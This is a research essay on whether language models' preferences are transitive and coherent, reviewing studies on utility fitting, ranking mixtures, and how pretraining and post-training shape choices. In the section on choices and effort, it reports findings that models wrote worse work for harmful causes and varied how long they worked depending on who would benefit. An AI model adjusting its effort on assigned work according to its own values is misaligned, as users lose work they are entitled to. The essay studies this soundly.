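The majorities follow the ranking A, B, C. Yet if each option had one score, with the same kind of noise for all, A over C would be the easiest choice of the three, because the gap between A's and C's scores is the sum of the other two gaps. Here it is less certain than B over C. This violates strong stochastic transitivity, which requires that if A over B and B over C each have a probability of at least one half, then

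P(A over C) ≥ the larger of P(A over B) and P(B over C)

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young tested seven open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters for such violations. Each model compared every pair of 50 items on four tasks: which joke is funnier, which person to sacrifice in a runaway-car dilemma, which American city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life. The researchers used four versions of each prompt, presented each pair in both orders, and labelled the options with random letters.

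Chance alone produces some violations, because each probability is estimated from a limited number of answers. To find out how many to expect, Chawla and colleagues scored each item by its average rate of winning and fitted a curve that turned differences in score into probabilities, requiring only that the probability never fall as the difference grew. They then simulated 1,000 sets of answers from this curve. In nearly every case, the models had significantly more violations than the simulations. The excess remained when they analyzed each prompt and order separately, so it did not come from pooling different prompts.

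Some violations were full preference cycles. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

Other violations were very small. The researchers measured how far P(A over C) fell short of the required level, averaged over sets of three items. Qwen 3.6 35B's average shortfall on city populations was only 0.0002 larger than the simulated one, while OLMo 3 7B's on the moral dilemmas was 0.092 larger.

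The test also assumes that the noise is the same for every item, whereas the model in *Utility Engineering* lets it vary. Suppose A, B and C have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 for A and B but 3 for C. The chooser then picks A over B with probability 0.92, B over C with probability 0.63 and A over C with probability 0.74. Strong stochastic transitivity would require at least 0.92 for the last choice, so one ranking with uneven noise can fail the test. But such a ranking cannot produce a majority cycle like GPT-OSS 20B's, because the item with the higher average utility is always the more likely choice.

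### How many rankings

Chawla and colleagues next fitted a model with up to five rankings. For each answer, the model draws ranking k with probability πk. It then flips a coin with probability αk, and otherwise follows the Bradley–Terry formula with that ranking's scores:

P(x over y) = Σ πk [ αk/2 + (1 − αk) σ(xk − yk) ]

Here xk and yk are the two items' scores in ranking k. The coin flip allows for responses in which a model refuses to decide and describes its choice as random.

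They report an effective number of rankings, which depends on how evenly the weights are spread. Two equally weighted rankings count as 2, while two weighted 90% and 10% count as about 1.4. The table gives their estimates, with asterisks where the fitting procedure did not converge properly.

| Model | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 2.99 | 4.08 |
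| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97* |

A single ranking was enough to fit Gemma 4 31B's choices on the moral dilemmas. The model protected children and pregnant women and sacrificed executives and criminals. Fitting the choices of people who had judged the same kind of dilemma took 2.57 rankings. The most common of these had a weight of 59% and resembled Gemma 4's, while another, with a weight of 26%, favored doctors and executives. For jokes, Gemma 4's choices took about three rankings to fit and those of its predecessor, Gemma 3, took one, so whether a single ranking fits a model's choices can depend on the subject.

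A model's choices may take several rankings to fit even if the model doesn't have several sets of values. City populations are a matter of fact, yet the choices of four of the seven models took at least two rankings to fit. Two of DeepSeek-R1 14B's rankings, with a combined weight of 41%, put Denver third among the 50 cities, while its main ranking put the city 41st. The researchers call this structured confusion. A student model could develop it from conflicting sources or from its own patchy memory.

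To check that the extra rankings were not just fitting noise, they hid all the answers for a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted them from the rest. The mixture usually matched or beat models with one ranking, and it gained most on the moral dilemmas and half-lives. However, both one-ranking models used the Bradley–Terry formula, so the mixture was not compared with a single ranking whose noise differed from item to item.

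Their own results suggest that competitor might do well. The fitted mixture had only one ranking in eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, and all eight still violated strong stochastic transitivity. One of them, OLMo 3 7B on half-lives, had one of the five largest excesses. Something other than a mixture of rankings must explain these violations, perhaps uneven noise or errors that affect several comparisons at once. The highest counts of rankings are also uncertain, because on artificial data the method recovered up to four rankings well but did worse with five, the most it allowed.

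Chawla and colleagues describe a language model as a "parliament of thoughts", which they trace to the millions of people who wrote the pretraining text and the many annotators whose judgments guide post-training. Such a model looks much like an exact copy of a composite teacher, questioned in separate conversations. But all seven models had been post-trained, so the researchers cannot tell which stage produced the rankings.

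A further test would be to ask a model several questions in one conversation. If each ranking belongs to a kind of author, the later answers should mostly follow the same ranking as the first. If the rankings are only a convenient way to summarise errors, the earlier answers should be much less useful for predicting the later ones. A tendency to agree with earlier answers could also make a model look consistent, so the questions would need to cover unrelated topics on which the fitted rankings predict different answers.

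### Few cycles, several rankings

Both groups can be right, partly because they measure different things. If the two teachers who share the answers 60–40 ranked all 500 outcomes, the majority answer would always match the first teacher's ranking, so none of the more than 20 million sets of three outcomes would contain a cycle. Mazeika and colleagues tested only whether their fitted utilities predicted which option the model favoured, so a single utility function could also score 100% on these teachers' combined answers. Strong stochastic transitivity would still fail, because it depends on how strongly the model favours each option.

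Cycles are easier to find in single answers than in majorities. If each of the three questions gets one answer, the two teachers' answers form a cycle 24% of the time (0.6 × 1.0 × 0.4). A cycle rate below 1% in single answers would mean that fewer than 1 in 24 sets of three are as contested as this one. That is plausible for a list that runs from kayaks to asteroid impacts, because even very different people would mostly agree on the ranking. The people in the moral dilemmas differ only in traits such as age, sex, occupation and whether they are crossing legally, so respondents could disagree more about how to rank them.

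The two groups also tested different models. The figure of less than 1% applies to the largest models in *Utility Engineering*, and the smaller ones had more cycles. The seven models with several rankings are all fairly small, and Mazeika and colleagues tested only one of them, Qwen 2.5 14B.

Strong stochastic transitivity is more sensitive than majority cycles to any pressure imitation exerts toward coherence. An exact copy of the two teachers has no majority cycles, so counting them could not reveal such pressure. But a student under pressure to have one score per option would move toward probabilities that satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, for example by choosing A over C more often. Researchers could detect this by testing both the student and its teacher for strong stochastic transitivity.

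### Choices and effort

A model might rank outcomes consistently without working harder to bring about the ones it ranks highly. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven instruction-tuned models. They first asked each model to choose between outcomes, such as saving people of different nationalities or adopting different policies, and fitted utilities to the choices as in *Utility Engineering*. The utilities predicted choices left out of the fitting with a mean accuracy of 0.944, and at least 0.889 for every model and type of outcome.

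They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won. For each task, the model wrote one version for an outcome from the top third of its ranking and another for an outcome from the bottom third. Three AI judges compared the two versions but were not told which outcome the sponsor would fund for each.

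| Comparison | Share of wins for the first version |
|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal for effort against ordinary prompt | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator against "skilled" one | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect. Larger differences in utility did not change this, and neither did letting the models reason before writing essays. The models could have done better, since directly asking them to try harder improved their work in 25 of the 28 combinations.

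In the last row, models wrote worse when winning would fund something harmful, which shows that a promised outcome can affect the quality of their work. However, Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to oppose, so this effect may come from post-training rather than from the measured utilities.

Studies of other behaviour also find that models' questionnaire choices differ from what they do elsewhere. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), models put more weight on a partner's payoff and on the environment when answering simple questions about their preferences than when playing strategic games. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), Yamin, Tang and colleagues inferred models' preferences from their medical decisions and stated probabilities. Many models were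 fairly coherent but poor at describing the preferences behind their decisions, or at adopting different ones when a user asked.

*Value Leakage* (2026) reports that when a task earned a donation, how long models kept working on it depended on who would receive the money. A model's values may therefore affect how long it works on a task, even if they don't affect the quality of a short essay.

One would expect this kind of gap from pure imitation, which scores a choice between two outcomes and an essay separately. An imitator would write better for a favoured cause only if the training text showed people doing so. But post-training that rewards good work whatever its purpose could also produce the gap, and all seven models were instruction-tuned. The result is clearer evidence against treating a fitted utility function as a goal.

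### Imitating a simulated assembly

Mazeika and colleagues also trained a student model on a teacher made up of several simulated people. They used census data to create profiles of American citizens and had Llama 3.3 70B play them. Six of these simulated citizens voted on each question about which of two outcomes was better. The researchers then trained the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, by cross-entropy, to match the share of votes for each option. A second term in the loss kept the student's internal activity on ordinary text close to what it had been before training.

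The student's agreement with the assembly's majority on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. The 373 outcomes form 69,378 possible pairs, and the training questions covered about 15% of them. Memorising the training answers therefore cannot explain the result, so the student must have learned something about each outcome that carried over to new pairs. This supports the idea that a student stores preferences in a compressed form, but it does not show that the form is a ranking, since a position on a circle would also carry over to new pairs.

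The panels were so small that their votes probably contained cycles. If 60% of all citizens prefer A to B, a random panel of six will have a majority for B 18% of the time and a tie another 28%. A student that learned only the broad pattern would not reproduce many of these chance results, so it would have fewer cycles than the votes it was trained on. Mazeika and colleagues measured the student's agreement with the assembly, its political bias and how often it picked its highest-utility option, but did not compare its cycles with those in the votes.

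## Whether coherence appears before or after post-training

Researchers can compare a base model with the assistant built from it to find out which stage of training makes a model's choices consistent. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) made this comparison in *Incoherent Values?*, and the base model did far worse on their main measure. Some of that gap may come from how they scored the two models.

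### Ladders of better options

Ajayi and colleagues took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and made each into a ladder of seven options, from T1 (worst) to T7 (best), by varying one property. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the variations. *Incoherent Values?*, a slide presentation from their lab, MINT, shows a ladder built around "A human is happy for ten minutes", which is T4. At T1 the person feels a faint flicker of contentment, and at T7 they feel a happiness more intense than any they have known.

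OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then checked 146 ladders, and 100 survived. A ladder survived only if GPT-5.5 preferred the higher option in at least 95% of direct comparisons and put all seven options in exactly the intended order. GPT-5.5 also judged whether each step changed only the intended property. Only nine ladders clearly passed that check at every step. Another 115 were let through with inconclusive results, so some steps may also change other properties.

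The models then chose between each option and the same 30 fixed alternatives, such as saving one alligator from death. They answered most questions 20 times, ten in each order. This gives 3,000 curves per model, each showing how often the model chose T1 through T7 over one alternative. A curve is strictly monotonic if it never falls.

Suppose a model prefers T4 to T3, but chooses T3 over the alligator 60% of the time and T4 over the alligator 40% of the time. Its preferences then form a cycle, because it prefers T4 to T3, T3 to the alligator, and the alligator to T4.

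A dip in the curve produces a cycle only if it crosses 50%, though MINT describes any dip as a cycle. If the rate falls from 90% for T3 to 80% for T4, the model still prefers both to the alligator. This dip does violate strong stochastic transitivity. A model that prefers T4 to T3, and chooses T3 over the alligator 90% of the time, should choose T4 over the alligator at least as often. A dip that stays below 50% also violates strong stochastic transitivity without producing a cycle. The failure rate on this test therefore doesn't measure how often cycles occur.

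Across the post-trained models, 97.3% of direct comparisons within a ladder followed the intended order. Yet on average, only 59.5% of curves were monotonic across all 16 model configurations. Ajayi and colleagues could not run the direct comparisons on the base model because they lacked the hardware at the time. Dips in the base model's curves therefore count as incoherence only if that model also ranks the items in each ladder in the intended order.

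### GLM-4.5 before and after post-training

The base model was GLM-4.5 from the Chinese company Z.ai. The post-trained version can answer with or without reasoning first.

| Model | Monotonic curves | R² | Curves with a significant upward trend | Held-out AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 base | 10.1% | 0.964 | 87.4% | 0.794 |
| Post-trained, no reasoning | 79.5% | 0.957 | 79.1% | 0.942 |
| Post-trained, with reasoning | 70.7% | 0.955 | 75.8% | 0.952 |

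R² measures how closely the model's curve matches the best-fitting curve that steadily rises or steadily falls. The column on upward trends uses the Jonckheere–Terpstra test, which checks for an overall tendency to choose higher options more often, even if there are isolated dips. The base model did slightly better than its post-trained version on both measures.

An appendix to the paper describes the base model's trend as strong but "wrongly-directed". That is hard to reconcile with the 87.4% figure, because the one-sided trend test counts only upward trends. More likely, the base model's curves mostly climb, with small dips.

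The strict test is very sensitive to small dips because all six steps in a curve must be right. If the steps were independent, a model that got 68% right would pass about 10% of the time, and one that got 96% right would pass about 79% of the time. Seven scores drawn at random would be in order only once in 5,040 tries, so even the base model passes roughly 500 times as often as chance would predict.

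### Probabilities against repeated answers

Ajayi and colleagues scored the base model from the probabilities it assigned to the answers. They scored all the other models by collecting 20 answers at temperature zero, where answers hardly vary. With two orders, an option's score is therefore usually 0, 0.5 or 1. Ties pass the strict test, so curves that take only these three values pass it much more easily.

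For example, suppose a model's probabilities of choosing each of the seven levels of happiness over the alligator are 0.05, 0.08, 0.07, 0.12, 0.18, 0.17 and 0.27. The curve based on these probabilities dips twice and fails. At temperature zero, the model would choose the alligator every time, so all seven scores would be zero and the curve would pass.

The reported figures suggest that the base model's scores were not limited to 0, 0.5 and 1. If a curve could take only those three values, a single dip would limit its R² to about 0.92. Given how many of the base model's curves failed and how many trended upward, its average R² could then have been at most about 0.94, but the reported average is 0.964.

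Flat curves count as monotonic, which considerably raises the scores of some post-trained models. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest share of monotonic curves, 80.1%, but only 58.0% of its curves had a significant upward trend. At least 22% of its curves were therefore counted as monotonic without such a trend. A model that would save the alligator whatever the level of happiness is not inconsistent, but its flat curve is a very weak test of consistency.

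The base model had the lowest AUC in the last column of the table, which seems to favour post-training, but AUC also depends on how decisive a model is. Ajayi and colleagues fitted a simple formula to 80% of each ladder's questions and used it to predict choices on the rest. The AUC is the chance that the formula gives a higher probability to a case where the model chose the ladder option than to one where it did not. A chooser with a perfect ranking who picked the better option only 79% of the time would score about 0.79 on a balanced set of questions, because nobody can predict which 21% will go the other way.

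Ajayi and colleagues could settle much of this by scoring both versions of GLM-4.5 from their probabilities and ignoring dips too small to matter. Until then, the safest conclusion is that post-training made the model's choices more decisive, but it is unclear whether it also gave the model a better ranking. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* found a few violations of transitivity in chat models and none in base models. The two results are compatible if base models choose noisily but follow a ranking on average.

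### Many personas, or one noisy one

MINT takes the GLM-4.5 result as strong evidence that a base model is a superposition of many possible personas and that post-training selects from them. But the result fits this view less well than it seems to.

Suppose 1,000 coherent authors all agree that each option on the happiness ladder is better than the one below. If 400 of them would choose T3 over the alligator, the same 400 would also choose T4 over it, and others might join them. The share who prefer the ladder option to the alligator therefore cannot fall as the options improve, so an exact copy of these authors would pass the strict test every time, however much they disagree about alligators.

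Something else must cause the dips. Some writers may order the ladder differently, which is more likely for religion or personal freedom than for happiness. Post-trained models did worst on those two subjects, and Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models were accurately reproducing disagreements in their training text. That may be right, but the final set has only one ladder on religion and three on personal freedom.

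The mix of authors could also change between options because the wording changes. T4 on the happiness ladder is a plain seven-word sentence, while its neighbours are long and carefully qualified, so a base model may well associate them with different writers. Post-training would then raise the score by making one character answer every version of the question, as MINT proposes. Alternatively, the base model may simply be an imperfect copy whose small errors show up when somebody scores its exact probabilities.

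One could tell these explanations apart by specifying a single author in the prompt, such as a retired vet in Leeds who wrote all the answers. If the base model's dips then mostly disappear, changes of persona were probably causing them. If the dips remain, imperfect copying or badly written steps are more likely causes.

### Selected imitation and reinforcement learning

Even if post-training makes GLM-4.5 more coherent, the comparison does not show which part is responsible. Reinforcement learning and imitation of chosen answers could each have this effect.

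The two can produce exactly the same student. For example, the pooled answers of the three strict teachers form a cycle in which each preference has 2/3 of the answers. An annotator who ranks A above B above C keeps every answer that agrees with this ranking and a quarter of the rest.

| Choice | Before selection | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.667 | 0.889 |
| B over C | 0.667 | 0.889 |
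| C over A | 0.667 | 0.333 |

The annotator removed the cycle from the data, so a student trained with cross-entropy to copy the remaining answers has the ranking A, B, C, although its loss contains nothing about rankings.

A developer could instead use the annotator's judgement as a reward, with 1 for an answer that agrees with the ranking and 0 for one that does not. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formula for the best student under a KL penalty. It multiplies each answer's original probability by the exponential of the reward divided by the penalty weight β, then rescales. When β is 0.72, an answer that agrees becomes four times as probable relative to one that does not. This produces the same probabilities as in the last column, so no test of the finished model's choices could reveal which method the developer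 had used.

In practice, reinforcement learning can also score a whole series of answers, as in the example of the 30 swaps. But comparing a base model with a finished assistant cannot separate the effect of such scoring from that of selection.

Reward models can also pass on what a model learned by imitation, because developers usually build them from pretrained language models. Christian and colleagues studied ten reward models and found that those built on Google's Gemma favoured words about relationships, while those built on Meta's Llama favoured words about achievement and freedom. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, a Gemma-based model scored "Love" highest and a Llama-based one scored "Freedom" highest, even though the same developer had trained both on the same comparisons. The pretrained models' probabilities already differed in the same way. The study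 did not measure whether the models' preferences were coherent.

Ajayi and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 Mini had more monotonic curves than GPT-5.4, both without reasoning (54.1% against 41.3%) and with it (74.3% against 58.6%). They conjecture that distillation makes small models more coherent than the large ones they learn from, which would be evidence that imitation exerts pressure toward coherence. But they do not establish that GPT-5.4 was Mini's teacher, and the still smaller GPT-5.4 Nano scored only 25.3% without reasoning. Differences in post-training could explain the pattern equally well.

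The effect of reasoning also varies by model. Reasoning raised the share of monotonic curves for all three sizes of GPT-5.4, for Opus 4.6 and for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, but lowered it for GLM-4.5.

### Following values from stage to stage

In *Value Drifts* (2025), Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues trained four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models themselves. The models first learned by imitation from either WildChat (real conversations with chatbots) or Alpaca (synthetic instructions), then underwent preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour chosen answers over rejected ones. At each checkpoint, the models answered 550 questions on subjects such as immigration and abortion, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer was supportive, opposed or neutral on the topic.

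Imitation changed the answers quickly. Training the 3-billion-parameter Llama on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 38 points, nearly all of it within the first 9% of training. Training on Alpaca instead left neutrality almost unchanged and raised support by 15 points. Preference optimisation on a standard dataset usually changed the answers less, partly because the chosen and rejected answers took similar positions, though one method raised support on climate change by 27 points. When the researchers built a dataset whose chosen and rejected answers clearly differed in values, preference optimisation could reshape the models' stances.

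Bhatia and colleagues show that training a model to imitate selected examples can set what it favours. They measured the values the model expresses, which doesn't establish whether those values are coherent. For example, a model that supports more immigration in half its answers and opposes it in the other half has the same average stance whether or not its answers to related questions are consistent with each other.

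Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) controlled the mixture of opinions more tightly in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* They used survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, had different majority answers. They made 11 training sets, varying one group's share of the answers from 0% to 100%, and used them to train three base models along five paths. One path used imitation alone. The other four began with imitation, then added direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers; GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning; or both, in either order.

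All five paths exaggerated the mixture, so the models sided with the more common group more often than the training answers did. This held when the researchers used the full probabilities instead of only the most probable answers, so the models were clearly not copying exactly. Imitation alone produced some of the strongest exaggeration, and the two paths that ended in GRPO produced the weakest.

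This could reflect either a pull toward one coherent persona or a tendency to exaggerate whatever the majority answered. The two explanations predict the same answers here, because within each training set the same group was in the majority on every question. They predict different results with the three strict teachers, where adopting one teacher's outlook would remove the cycle and exaggerating each majority would strengthen it.

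The training also shifted the models' answers to questions it had not covered towards the favoured group, though by a smaller amount, which is some evidence for the shared outlook. In another experiment, Llama models with a strong leaning were trained again on a balanced mixture. Imitation brought them back to roughly equal agreement with both parties, whereas DPO barely changed their leaning. Like Bhatia and colleagues, Liu and colleagues measured whose opinions the models expressed and did not test for preference cycles.

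*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) also separates imitation of chosen answers from the preference training that follows, and measures the models throughout the second stage. However, its starting models had already been instruction-tuned, and it studies how models weigh values against one another.

### Preference strength after further imitation

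In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) provide the newest evidence from different stages of training. They trained models on synthetic documents to give them new beliefs or habits, and checked what else changed. One measure was how decisively the models chose among 500 outcomes. They fitted a Thurstone model, as in *Utility Engineering*, took each pair's fitted probability P, and averaged |2P − 1| over the pairs, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. A model that follows one ranking nine times in ten on every pair scores 80, and one that chooses at random scores 0.

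An exact copy of the three strict teachers would also score 0, because the best fit to a symmetric cycle gives every option the same utility. A perfectly coherent model that was indifferent among all the options would score 0 too. The measure therefore reflects both consistency and strength of preference.

Training the finished assistants on the documents with ordinary next-token prediction made them much less decisive. Qwen3-14B's score fell from 65.3 to 33.4 and Llama 3.3 70B's from 84.8 to 41.6. Nutter and colleagues also trained the base models on the same documents and added the resulting parameter changes to the assistants, which they call grafting. This reduced decisiveness less, with Qwen scoring 44.5 and Llama 73.3. With OLMo-3-32B, whose developers published its intermediate checkpoints, grafting did not reduce decisiveness, while training any of the post-trained checkpoints directly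 lowered the final assistant's score by 17 to 29 points. Because the loss function and documents were the same in each case, most of the drop seems to come from disrupting what post-training had built, not from cross-entropy itself.

The paper's other comparisons suggest that imitation can make a model decisive without reinforcement learning, but does not always do so. Qwen3-14B's base model scored 18 after light post-training on 200,000 examples, against 65.3 for the official assistant. A 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model scored 62 after supervised fine-tuning and before reinforcement learning. These models differ in size and data, so the figures do not isolate a cause. Earlier reinforcement learning might also have shaped the models that wrote the fine-tuning answers, in which case imitation would be passing on its effects.

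*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) measures another kind of consistency, whether a model contradicts itself when asked for several answers. Models fine-tuned on narrow data contradicted themselves more often. Adding reasoning to the training answers did not fully restore their consistency, and changing the tone of politically slanted answers about economics made no discernible difference. Mixing innocuous data into the economics training restored consistency. The choice of data can evidently change a model's consistency a good deal.

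### Economic preferences

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) measured coherence by asking 12 models to choose between pairs of investments that differed in expected return and risk. If a model chose A over B and B over C, they checked whether it also chose A over C. After they cancelled out the effect of option order, it did so between 85.7% and 100% of the time, depending on the model. Random choices would agree half the time.

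The models did worse in other ways. When offered two identical investments, several almost always picked the one in a particular position. Adding a third investment that was plainly worse than both often changed the relative odds of choosing the original two, which would not happen if choices depended on one fixed score per option.

Despite the word "innate" in the title, the study tested only chat or instruction-tuned models, so the results cannot show what pretraining alone produces. Investments described by two numbers are also an easy test of transitivity, since a simple formula can rank them all.

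Their fine-tuning experiment is more informative about training objectives. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to match the log-odds implied by a utility function with a particular attitude to risk. This is imitation of a very simple teacher, though with squared error or a similar loss instead of cross-entropy. The model acquired the intended attitude to risk and applied it to choices it had not seen.

The full training objective also directly penalized cycles, which cross-entropy does not, but the penalty brought no visible benefit. For the more risk-averse target, the model trained with the full objective scored 0.958 on transitivity, with cycles in five of 120 sets of three. The model had scored 0.994 before training and 0.999 after training with an earlier, simpler objective. Several other terms changed at the same time, so the penalty may not have caused the decline. The target was already coherent,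 and copying it closely was enough to keep the model's preferences transitive.

### Isolating the effect of the loss

None of these studies compares a cyclic teacher with a coherent one while keeping everything else fixed. A researcher could make this comparison using made-up goods among which the base model has no preference. A composite teacher would choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each with probability 2/3. A matched teacher would differ only in choosing A over C with probability 2/3. The lowest possible loss is 0.637 nats per question for both, so cross-entropy itself does not favor learning one better than the other.

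The researcher would train many copies of the same base model on each of two teachers, one whose preferences form a ranking and one whose preferences form a cycle. Each question would be in a separate conversation, and the two goods would appear equally often in either order. If the copies matched the ranking more closely than the cycle, something in the network or the optimiser would be favouring coherence. Both teachers are needed because an undertrained student drifts toward 50–50 on every question, which weakens a cycle without creating a ranking. Using several model sizes and many more than three goods would show whether the ranking's advantage shrinks as capacity grows.

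Four further groups would separate the parts of post-training, all starting from students of the cyclic teacher:

| Group | Answers used in training | Objective |
|---|---|---|
| Unselected imitation | The teacher's answers | Cross-entropy |
| Selected imitation | Those the annotator keeps | Cross-entropy |
| Reinforcement learning | The student's own | The annotator's reward, with a KL penalty |
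| Copied reinforcement learning | Written by the finished students of the group above | Cross-entropy |

The strength of selection would have to match the reward and penalty, as in the example with a factor of four. If selected imitation and reinforcement learning produced equally coherent students, the annotator's choices would explain the coherence. If reinforcement learning produced more coherent students, its sampling or optimisation would be adding to the effect. The last group would show how much of that improvement imitation can pass on.

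The annotator's own ranking would influence these results, so the researcher should repeat the experiment with an annotator who judges only how clearly an answer is written. Clarity doesn't depend on whether the answer is A or B, so the best student should keep the cycle at 2/3 under every objective. A consistent move toward a ranking would then be evidence that training itself exerts pressure. The researcher would need to read every student's probabilities directly to detect this move, because answering at temperature zero would turn 2/3 into certainty and hide it.
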